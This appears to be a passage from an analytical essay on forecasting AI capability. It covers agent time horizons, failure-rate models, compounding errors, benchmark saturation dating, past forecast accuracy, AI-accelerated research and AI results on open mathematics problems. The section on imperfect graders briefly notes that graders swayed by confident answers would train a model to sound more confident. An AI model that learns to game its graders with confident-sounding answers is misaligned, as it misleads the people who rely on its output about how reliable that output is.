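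*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a rival explanation for why success declines with task length, one that fits the data about as well and doesn't assume that a task is a chain of steps. It treats the agent and the task as two players, each with a Bradley–Terry score, which measures strength like a chess rating. In the simplest form, the agent's chance of winning is h / (h + t), where h is its 50% horizon and t is the task's length, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

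| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, half-life model | 80% horizon, rating model | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 23 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 34 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | nearly 4 h | about 3 h | just over 1 h |

Ord's half-life model overestimates success on short tasks every time, and by more for newer AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts about a third. Each estimate is noisy, but if the model were right, we would expect it to underestimate success in some cases.

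Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k:

success = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and had changed little as models improved. For people, k was about 0.37. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

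### Bad luck or hard tasks

A falling failure rate doesn't show that agents get more reliable once they are well into a task, because the rate also falls when hard tasks fail early and leave mostly easy ones running. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 5% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. In the first hour, the average failure rate is 27.5%. After four hours, most of the hard tasks have failed, and the rate among those still running is about 8%, even though it never changed within any task.

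Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao proved the general case, that a curve like METR's, with β of 1 or less, could come equally well from tasks with constant failure rates or from tasks in which the rate rises.

Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and they usually all pass or all fail. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third.

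That is hard to reconcile with compounding errors as the main cause of failure, at least if the chance of a slip is similar from task to task. Many of the failed tasks probably required something GPT-5 couldn't do, so trying again didn't help. This is mildly encouraging for saturation, since a better model can learn to do what GPT-5 couldn't and then pass every time. It is also good for anyone delegating work, because consistent failures are easier to avoid than random ones.

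Zhao also used METR's repeated runs to check whether the failure rate falls during a task, and found no evidence that it does. For each of the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggested that it rises. But this interpretation assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task, and Zhao's experiments show that this can be false.

### When a longer task makes each step harder

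Under the simple model pⁿ, a step is equally difficult wherever it comes in a task. If a task's length makes its steps harder, extrapolating from short tasks will overestimate success on long ones.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a task that needed almost no reasoning. The model received a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, and a list of words to look up. On each turn, it had to add the numbers to a running total. The researchers supplied both the knowledge and the plan, so any failure had to come from executing the steps.

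Sinha and colleagues found that models that answered without first reasoning got worse as the task went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers held the turn fixed and varied the number of errors in the preceding answers, models did better after fewer errors. They call this effect self-conditioning. A language model continues the text it is given, so wrong sums in its history make further wrong sums more likely. Larger models had the same problem.

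Reasoning before each answer reduced it and let models carry out far more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first, struggled with two steps, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed about 200 and GPT-5 more than 1,000. Later models largely overcame what had looked like a basic weakness of language models, at least on this task.

Sinha and colleagues also point out that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on a test of single steps. If errors purely compound, the same gain extends the length of task a model can finish half the time from 69 steps to about 690.

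Reasoning doesn't remove every effect of length. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before answering, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. Each 24-step chain was also the first half of a 48-step chain. The model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short chains, but got those same steps right in only 573 of 800 runs on the long ones.

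Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the long version's prompt, though they added only 144 tokens. The effect was larger on a second model, gpt-oss-20b, where doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the first 48 steps by 31.5 percentage points. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct halfway result and asked for the second half as a separate task, its error rate fell back to the short-task level. Both models are small by current standards, and neither was acting as an agent, so we can infer little about frontier agents from the size of the effect.

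Even this kind of degradation mainly delays the rise in scores. Suppose the error rate per step doubles whenever a task gets twice as long. A benchmark with ten times as many steps then needs a hundredfold improvement instead of a tenfold one, so its scores start rising two years after the shorter benchmark's rather than one. The rise still requires a 22-fold fall in errors, which takes the same 16 months if errors on long tasks fall as fast as errors on short ones.

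### The horizon residual

To tell ordinary compounding from something specific to long tasks, we need to know what compounding alone would predict. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues propose splitting a long task into stages and running the same agent on each stage from a clean starting point, with the earlier stages already done correctly. Multiplying the success rates gives an expected score for the whole task. The horizon residual compares it with the score when the agent does everything itself:

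residual = ln(expected success / observed success)

In their example, an agent has to make four repairs to a program and succeeds at each one 80% of the time from a clean start. Compounding predicts a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of completing all four. If the agent manages only 10%, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41, which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as compounding predicts. A residual of zero means compounding is enough to explain the failures. A negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it found and fixed its own mistakes.

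Zhao's arithmetic chains are a rough real example. The success rate on 24 steps was 87%, so if the next 24 steps were equally hard, at least 76% of runs should get all 48 right. Zhao's published figures imply that at most 22% did. The residual is therefore at least 1.2, and the simple model pⁿ would have greatly overestimated the success rate.

Results on software tasks are similar. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 bugs in 100 chains, where each fix builds on the code left by the one before. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the earlier ones had been fixed correctly for them, but 36.5% when they had to work with their own earlier changes. Of the 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs the same agents could fix from a clean start.

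SWE-Milestone has 98 development milestones in seven codebases. Scores were around 80% or higher on separate milestones, but the best score for continuous work was 38%. Some of that gap could simply be errors compounding, since a failed milestone can block the ones that depend on it.

The residual shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause, because a messy codebase, a distracting history and a forgotten goal could all produce the same number. It also becomes unreliable when expected success is close to zero, which is common for the longest tasks. Its value depends on where the researchers put the checkpoints and how much information they give the agent at each one.

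Whether errors add up also depends on how much later stages rely on earlier ones. When a hundred files are renamed, a mistake in one name need not affect the others. Changing a database's structure and then updating every program that uses it may take only four stages, but a mistake in the first can spoil the rest. Benchmarks that classify both tasks simply as long will give confusing results about whether errors compound.

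### Nearly finished tasks

An agent can also get most of a task right and still fail it. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, such as repairing a robot's mapping software or reproducing an experiment. Each task has several subtasks, and a program awards credit for each. An agent passes a task if it earns at least 95% of the credit.

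The best model in the October 2026 results, Grok 4.5, passed 13 of the 46 tasks, or 28.3%, and completed 19.6% perfectly, but it earned 51% of the available credit on average. Across all models, 50 of 782 runs passed, and another 90 earned between 75% and 95% of the credit. If those 90 had also passed, the average pass rate would have been about 18% instead of 6.4%.

If each task had five equal subtasks and Grok 4.5 had an independent 51% chance of completing each one, its errors would compound and it would complete only about 3% of tasks perfectly, far below the actual 19.6%. This is only a rough check, because tasks differ in how many subtasks they have and some subtasks give partial credit. But it suggests, as METR's repeated runs do, that success depends heavily on which task the agent gets.

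Some runs failed because the agent ran out of time, not because it made a mistake. Agents had 90 minutes, and MiniMax M3 used all of it on average. In other runs, the agent stopped too early or didn't check its work properly. A longer limit could help only the runs that ran out of time.

The models tested include GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed 15.2%, but no Claude or GPT-6 models. The best current agents may well score higher than 28.3%.

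### Recovering from mistakes

The main reply to the compounding argument is that agents can fix their mistakes. If an agent catches and repairs a share r of them, the formula becomes

success = e^(−nε(1 − r))

With 99% accuracy per step, an agent that never recovers from mistakes has almost no chance of completing a 1,000-step task. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes, its chance is 37%, and if it repairs 99%, its chance is 90%. Repairing 90% of mistakes thus helps exactly as much as making 90% fewer, and developers can work on both.

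There is some evidence that models are getting better at recovering from mistakes. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs for the original paper and found that GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that failed, while newer models were much better at adapting. They also found that agents still struggled in messier environments that gave no clear feedback.

An agent can't repair a mistake it doesn't notice. Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside evidence. A programmer's tests provide that evidence, and so did the judge on EdgeBench, where an agent lost only time if it submitted a bad version. An agent that sends an advertiser a mistaken email gets no error message and can't take the email back.

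Retrying helps only if another attempt has a real chance of succeeding. In the four-repair example, one retry per repair would raise the success rate from 80% to 96% for each repair and from 41% to 85% for the whole job. This assumes that tests catch every failure and that the second attempt is independent of the first. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the attempts are often not independent.

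People's success rates also fall more slowly with task length than a half-life would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The curve could also be flatter because the group mixed stronger and weaker people, which would have the same effect as mixing easy and hard tasks.

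### Why 50% may not be enough

Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how easy it is to check the work. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours, and checking an agent's version takes one. If the agent succeeds half the time, the person spends one hour checking and an average of four redoing failed work, for a total of five hours instead of eight.

Suppose nobody checks the agent's work, and delegating a job saves $400 but a bad result costs $20,000. The agent then has to succeed more than 98% of the time to break even. Work such as driving demands a much higher success rate. Many office jobs fall in between, because a mistake is expensive but a careful check would take almost as long as the job.

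High reliability greatly shortens the tasks a model can handle. For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the three curves give these horizons:

| Curve | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 9 min |
| METR's curve, 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon | 2 h | 47 min | 3 min |
| Weibull curve, k = 0.6 | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 30 seconds |

The curves are fairly close at 80% but differ by a factor of about 17 at 99%. METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, so we can't use the data to choose between them. Ord compared fitted versions of those two, estimated a twentyfold gap between their 99% horizons, and concluded that these horizons are deeply uncertain.

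If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curves relating success rate to task length keep their shape, models will reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length 22 to 37 months after they reach 50%. METR also expects horizons at high reliability to follow a trend similar to that of the horizons it measures.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. Even if no tasks were broken, an agent would have to pass about 300 in a row to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. METR's January suite had only 228 tasks, of all lengths. An agent that passed all 46 tasks in Li and colleagues' benchmark would have saturated it, but could still fail one such task in 16.

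## Shared ability across benchmarks and the record of forecasts

The newest benchmarks of long tasks have too little history to extrapolate from alone. But if scores on different benchmarks rise from a largely shared ability, as the second half of premise 3 claims, a forecaster can use older benchmarks to estimate how fast that ability is growing. A few early scores on the new benchmark can then be used to estimate how much further the ability has to grow before the benchmark saturates.

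### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built in their Rosetta Stone paper. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, every model has an ability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. ARC-AGI and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. Raising a score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 13 points of extra ability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

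Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. No model has scores on every test, but enough models have scores on several of the same tests to link them all. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It has no maximum, and Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on it.

The fit doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force ability to rise steadily. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues still found that the ability of the best models had grown roughly in a straight line, which makes extrapolation tempting.

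According to Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 on its index in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year would double the horizon every 4.3 months, within the range of METR's own estimates.

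### Dating a new benchmark

Suppose a new benchmark comes out in November 2026, and a model with 174 points scores 10% on it. By the formula, the benchmark's difficulty is then 2.2/α points above the model's ability. Getting from 50% to 90% takes another 2.2/α points. If the frontier gains g points a year, then

years to 50% = 2.2 / (αg)

years to 90% = 4.4 / (αg)

With g at 14 and the two slopes above, the forecasts are:

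| Slope | Difficulty | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 184.5 | August 2027 | May 2028 |
| 0.08 | 201.5 | November 2028 | October 2030 |

On release day, the best model scores 10% on both benchmarks, but one saturates more than two years before the other. To tell them apart early, a forecaster needs scores from weaker models. A model with 169 points should score about 4% on the steep benchmark and 7% on the shallow one. On a 100-question test, that is a difference of three questions, which could easily be due to chance.

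Ho and colleagues also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score close to zero on them. If so, forecasts based on these estimates would predict saturation later than it will occur. The estimates should improve once several models score between 20% and 80%, but by then the benchmark will be much closer to saturation.

### How much one ability explains

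Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, applies principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum, or component, accounts for about half of the variance. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath's hardest tier, so a model's value on this component is close to an average of its benchmark scores.

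Most of the remaining components are no larger than those Burnham found in random data of the same shape. The one possible exception is a second component of borderline significance. It gives positive weight to agent benchmarks, including a simulated company, two tests of desktop use and a factory-building game. It gives negative weight to video understanding, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath tier. This component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. GPT-5 scored lowest.

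Burnham describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, improving one underlying ability improves every score. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Burnham takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude Fable 5 later led on FrontierMath's hardest tier for a while, but that fits either world, since Anthropic may have started investing in mathematics too.

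In the deep world, scores on benchmarks of unusual work rise even if no developer has heard of those benchmarks. Somebody has to collect the training data and pay for the computation in the contingent world, so scores keep rising on all benchmarks only while there is money to fund this.

Correlations between benchmark scores can't settle whether the benchmarks measure a shared ability. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it is nearly as high across fields (0.68) as within them (0.79). But the models span several years, and newer ones are better at almost everything, so scores could correlate even if the benchmarks measured separate abilities that improved over the same period. The correlations do show that progress has been broad, which is enough for a forecast as long as progress stays broad.

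Differences between fields have been fairly small when measured in time. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down Astra's overall score of 166 points by field. Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores is about five months of progress at the recent trend. Someone who used Astra's overall score to forecast a programming benchmark would have been off by a couple of months.

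The single scale works much less well when it includes people. Most people do nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles and little better than chance on GPQA, while many models have done the opposite. No single number can rank both groups correctly on both tests. A high index score therefore shows how a model compares with other models, but not which human tasks it still can't do.

### Do exam scores predict agents' scores?

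METR's time horizons come from agents working on tasks, so they offer a good test of whether scores on static benchmarks predict performance on that kind of work. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their estimates of model ability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models in METR's data, then used it to predict the rest. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85. Using GPQA Diamond scores alone gave an R² of 0.75, even though that benchmark consists of multiple-choice science questions and METR's tasks are mostly programming.

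SWE-bench Verified, which consists of programming tasks, had a negative R², meaning that it predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every model. The median R² for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had the highest, 0.97, but with only about ten models. With so few models, the order of the benchmarks means little, though the combined scale seems to predict better than a typical single test.

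An R² of 0.85 also allows large errors, because horizons in METR's data range from seconds to hours. If their standard deviation is three doublings, the typical error is about 1.2 doublings, or more than a factor of two.

Static test scores are a decent guide to how good next year's agents will be, but they don't help much in picking the best agent among models of the same generation. The weak correlation between long reading tests and agent performance suggests this.

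### What forecasters got wrong

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published the results of a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified by extrapolating the ratings that models earn when people compare their answers, then converting those ratings into benchmark scores. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Cotra relied more on judgment in their forecasts.

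| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, start of 2026, best agents | Pimpale and colleagues | 87% | about 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified, start of 2026, simple agents | Pimpale and colleagues | 54% | over 70% |
| 50% time horizon, August 2025 | Greenblatt | perhaps 8 hours | 2 h 17 min |
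| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | Cotra | 24 hours | 50 to 60 hours on METR's latest trend |

The worst miss was on MATH. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected a score of about 50% in 2025, and a Google model reached it in June 2022. They had seen almost no progress on the benchmark, because the best models were still on the flat early part of the S-curve.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case the recent faster growth continued. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. By March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November extrapolation falls between the two guesses, though the comparison is rough because METR's tasks have changed since.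 Cotra's January forecast missed by a little over one doubling, or about four or five months of growth.

Greenblatt has forecast progress that was too fast and, later, too slow. In early 2025 Greenblatt saw good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. Greenblatt then forecast slower progress, with the horizon doubling about every 170 days, which would have put it at about 15 hours in November 2026. By then the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt also expected progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about two times.

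Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report an even more recent surprise in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They interpret METR's results to mean that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its previous rate. Even the most aggressive of the forecasts they had published less than three months earlier gave this less than a 4% chance.

Most of the errors, including the largest, were underestimates of progress. These forecasts aren't a fair sample, because forecasters tend to write about surprises, and nearly everyone forecasting in 2025 or 2026 was looking at the same METR chart. But it is hard to find a well-known benchmark of this kind that lasted several years longer than forecasters expected.

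These forecasts were about scores, time horizons or the pace of research, not deployment. Forecasts about real work exist, but their dates haven't arrived. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Index scores and the record of benchmark forecasts are little help in judging these predictions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two models at the top of the index still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

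### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. For the assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

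The published evidence is mostly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and the ratio for all developers together is 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

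METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

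The data could also reflect a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of models. Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, could fit the released models alone, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the data and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well.

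A one-off jump in scores brings every forecast date forward by the same amount, whereas a faster trend brings distant dates forward by more than near ones. At 14 points a year, a jump of ten points brings a date forward by about nine months, whether it was 2028 or 2035. Doubling the pace halves every wait, so a date one year away comes six months sooner and a date eight years away comes four years sooner. In the example above, the steep benchmark would then reach 90% in August 2027, when it would otherwise have reached 50%.

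### Why a changing pace weakens a fitted curve

In the formulas for dating a benchmark, the slope α and the pace g appear only as a product. Someone who fits a logistic curve to one benchmark's scores over time estimates that product and assumes it will stay constant. If the pace doubles halfway through, a curve that fits the first half perfectly can still mispredict the second half.

The pace has probably changed more than once. Ho and colleagues found that progress across all developers sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models. Their method isn't very reliable, since it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But growth on METR's original task suite was also faster in 2024. If METR is right about Anthropic, a line through all of that company's models since 2023 averages three different speeds, the slowest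 of which is the least relevant to forecasting next year.

Ho and colleagues tested what happens when a forecaster misses such a change. They extrapolated from the data available at the start of September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, and slightly underestimated the following year's progress. This is reassuring about short forecasts, because that was nearly the worst possible date to forecast from. Even a large change in pace has little time to add up over a single year.

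The new pace may not last either. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers for overall progress to double. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows as before, better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods:

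speed-up in work = (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9

Researchers also use up the easy improvements sooner, so they need even more help to maintain the same pace. Cotra guesses that their work is currently sped up about tenfold, though she is very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

On this account, AI has to keep becoming more useful to researchers for progress to continue at its new pace. If its usefulness stops growing, progress slows again. If it grows quickly enough, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Extending the last twelve months of progress in a straight line would predict neither the slowdown nor the acceleration.

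### Patel and Erdil

Patel is among those who have recently shortened their forecasts. In 2025, Patel argued that companies were slow to transform their work with AI because language models didn't learn on the job, which made it hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of them. Earlier in 2026, Patel would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, Patel announced a change of mind, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

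Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, he gave about a 20% chance that a feedback loop in AI research would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Perfect scores on today's agent benchmarks by 2028 would fit both forecasts. Patel's forecast would require them, or something similar, while Erdil's puts the automation of all work more than a decade later.

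## Work that needs judgment or new ideas

The advances that changed Patel's mind came in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. Premise 4 is that the training behind these advances also works where success is slow or expensive to check, or where people disagree about whether it has been achieved. If it doesn't, models could prove famous theorems and still be bad at deciding what to work on next.

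### Learning from answers a machine can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can score attempts at verifiable tasks, such as software patches with tests or mathematics questions with known answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a widely copied version of the method. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer i earns a reward rᵢ, which is essentially 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then uses each answer's advantage over the rest of the group:

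Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning behind the right answers more likely, without anyone showing the model how to solve the problem. With this training alone, DeepSeek's model raised its score on the AIME mathematics contest from about 16% to over 70%.

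If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt gets at least one right answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16. Developers therefore need many problems that the model can sometimes solve, and programming and mathematics have plenty of them.

Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump on its measures of programming and mathematics, then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. It notes that answers in these fields are easy to check automatically. But developers also gave models more computation for reasoning at about the same time, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the improvement.

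Other kinds of work may lack an easy check because success is slow to appear or because people disagree about what counts as success. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing, though most experts might agree in the end, while two good editors may never agree about the quality of a short story.

Disagreement alone doesn't make training impossible. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects a fraction m of good answers and wrongly accepts a fraction f of bad ones. Good answers then earn more than bad ones by an average of

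1 − m − f

With a perfect checker, the difference between the pass rates of good and bad work is 1. If the grader is wrong a third of the time in both directions, the difference falls to 1/3, and training needs about nine times as many grades to detect it. A rich company could pay for that. Consistent errors are a bigger problem. If graders are too easily impressed by confident answers, buying more grades just trains the model to sound more confident.

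### Originality is a separate property

People often expect AI to struggle with original work, but some original work is easy to check and some routine work is not.

| | A machine can check it | Experts or time must judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Fixing a bug that a test exposes | Deciding which complaint to answer first |
| Original | Proving an open conjecture in Lean | Choosing a research direction |

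Mathematics has recently provided a lot of evidence about original work that a machine can check. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. In the six months to early December 2026, people and AI systems resolved 32, more than in the period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. The solutions include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's Claude models.

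This method guards against cherry-picking, because mathematicians chose which problems to discuss, not the companies whose models solved them. But it favours famous problems with exact statements. We also can't use it to predict when the remaining problems will be solved, because they are probably harder.

OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on a single day in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that its model had tried about 4,000, so it made progress on about 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. A low success rate is good enough when a computer can pick out the successes, even though 9% would be a poor score on most benchmarks. If an expert instead took a week to check each of the 4,000 attempts, the checking would take about 80 working years.

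Even here, only part of the checking was automatic. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Experts have to read the others. By the time Leech and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 more.

Counterexamples may require little originality, since a computer might find them by trying many cases, but they made up only 21% of OpenAI's results. djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade.

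Mathematicians who know the methods disagree about how new the ideas were. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick, along with two papers that had developed it, to solve two problems that Sauer thinks "could not be farther apart". Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative". In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers.

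Leech and colleagues are more doubtful about one of the most celebrated results, which narrowed the region where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function could lie. They quote the verdict "nothing much" on its originality, though with a question mark. The paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

Sauer's trick also applied an existing method in an unexpected place, and Sauer repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them. If we call people original for reusing methods this way, we should say the same of a model. In any case, the approach was enough to solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

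People had chosen those problems, however, and Lean can confirm only that a theorem is true, not that it was worth proving. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, worries that good open problems are becoming scarce, and compares this to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Anyone can invent endless problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most of them would teach us nothing about other questions. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, accepts that machines may generate more and more of the proofs, but still sees asking questions and understanding as the purpose of the field.

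ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) is an attempt to automate some of this judgment. Language models compare pairs of problems, and a statistical model turns the comparisons into a ranking by importance. OpenAI's release covered 90 of the 500. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus, so it could reflect text about famous problems in the models' training data as much as any insight into which problems matter.

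### Turning open problems into a benchmark

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that no mathematician has answered. Each contributor supplies a problem and a program that can verify a solution without being given the answer in advance, just as someone can check a finished sudoku without being able to solve it. This works well when the answer is an object with properties that a program can test, but less well when it is a general argument written in prose.

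Greg Burnham, who reviews every problem, said on Epoch AI's podcast that the main bottleneck is thinking of them. Each has to be unsolved, reasonably interesting and easy to verify, a combination he admits is somewhat unnatural. AI systems could help contributors write the verification programs, but he didn't find them very good at coming up with suitable problems.

Left to Solve, a website where people can run their own AI agents on open problems, uses Lean to decide whether a proof counts. It lists 57,410 problems, but only 1,939 of them, about 3%, are stated in Lean. Someone has to translate the rest, and a mistake in the translation could let an agent prove the wrong thing.

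One big advantage of testing models on open problems is that the models can't have memorized the solutions. This advantage disappears once someone publishes a solution, because later models may have been trained on it. A fair comparison therefore has to use problems that are still unsolved when all the models try them.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that no program can grade. In one, a model had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's researchers scored the design. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

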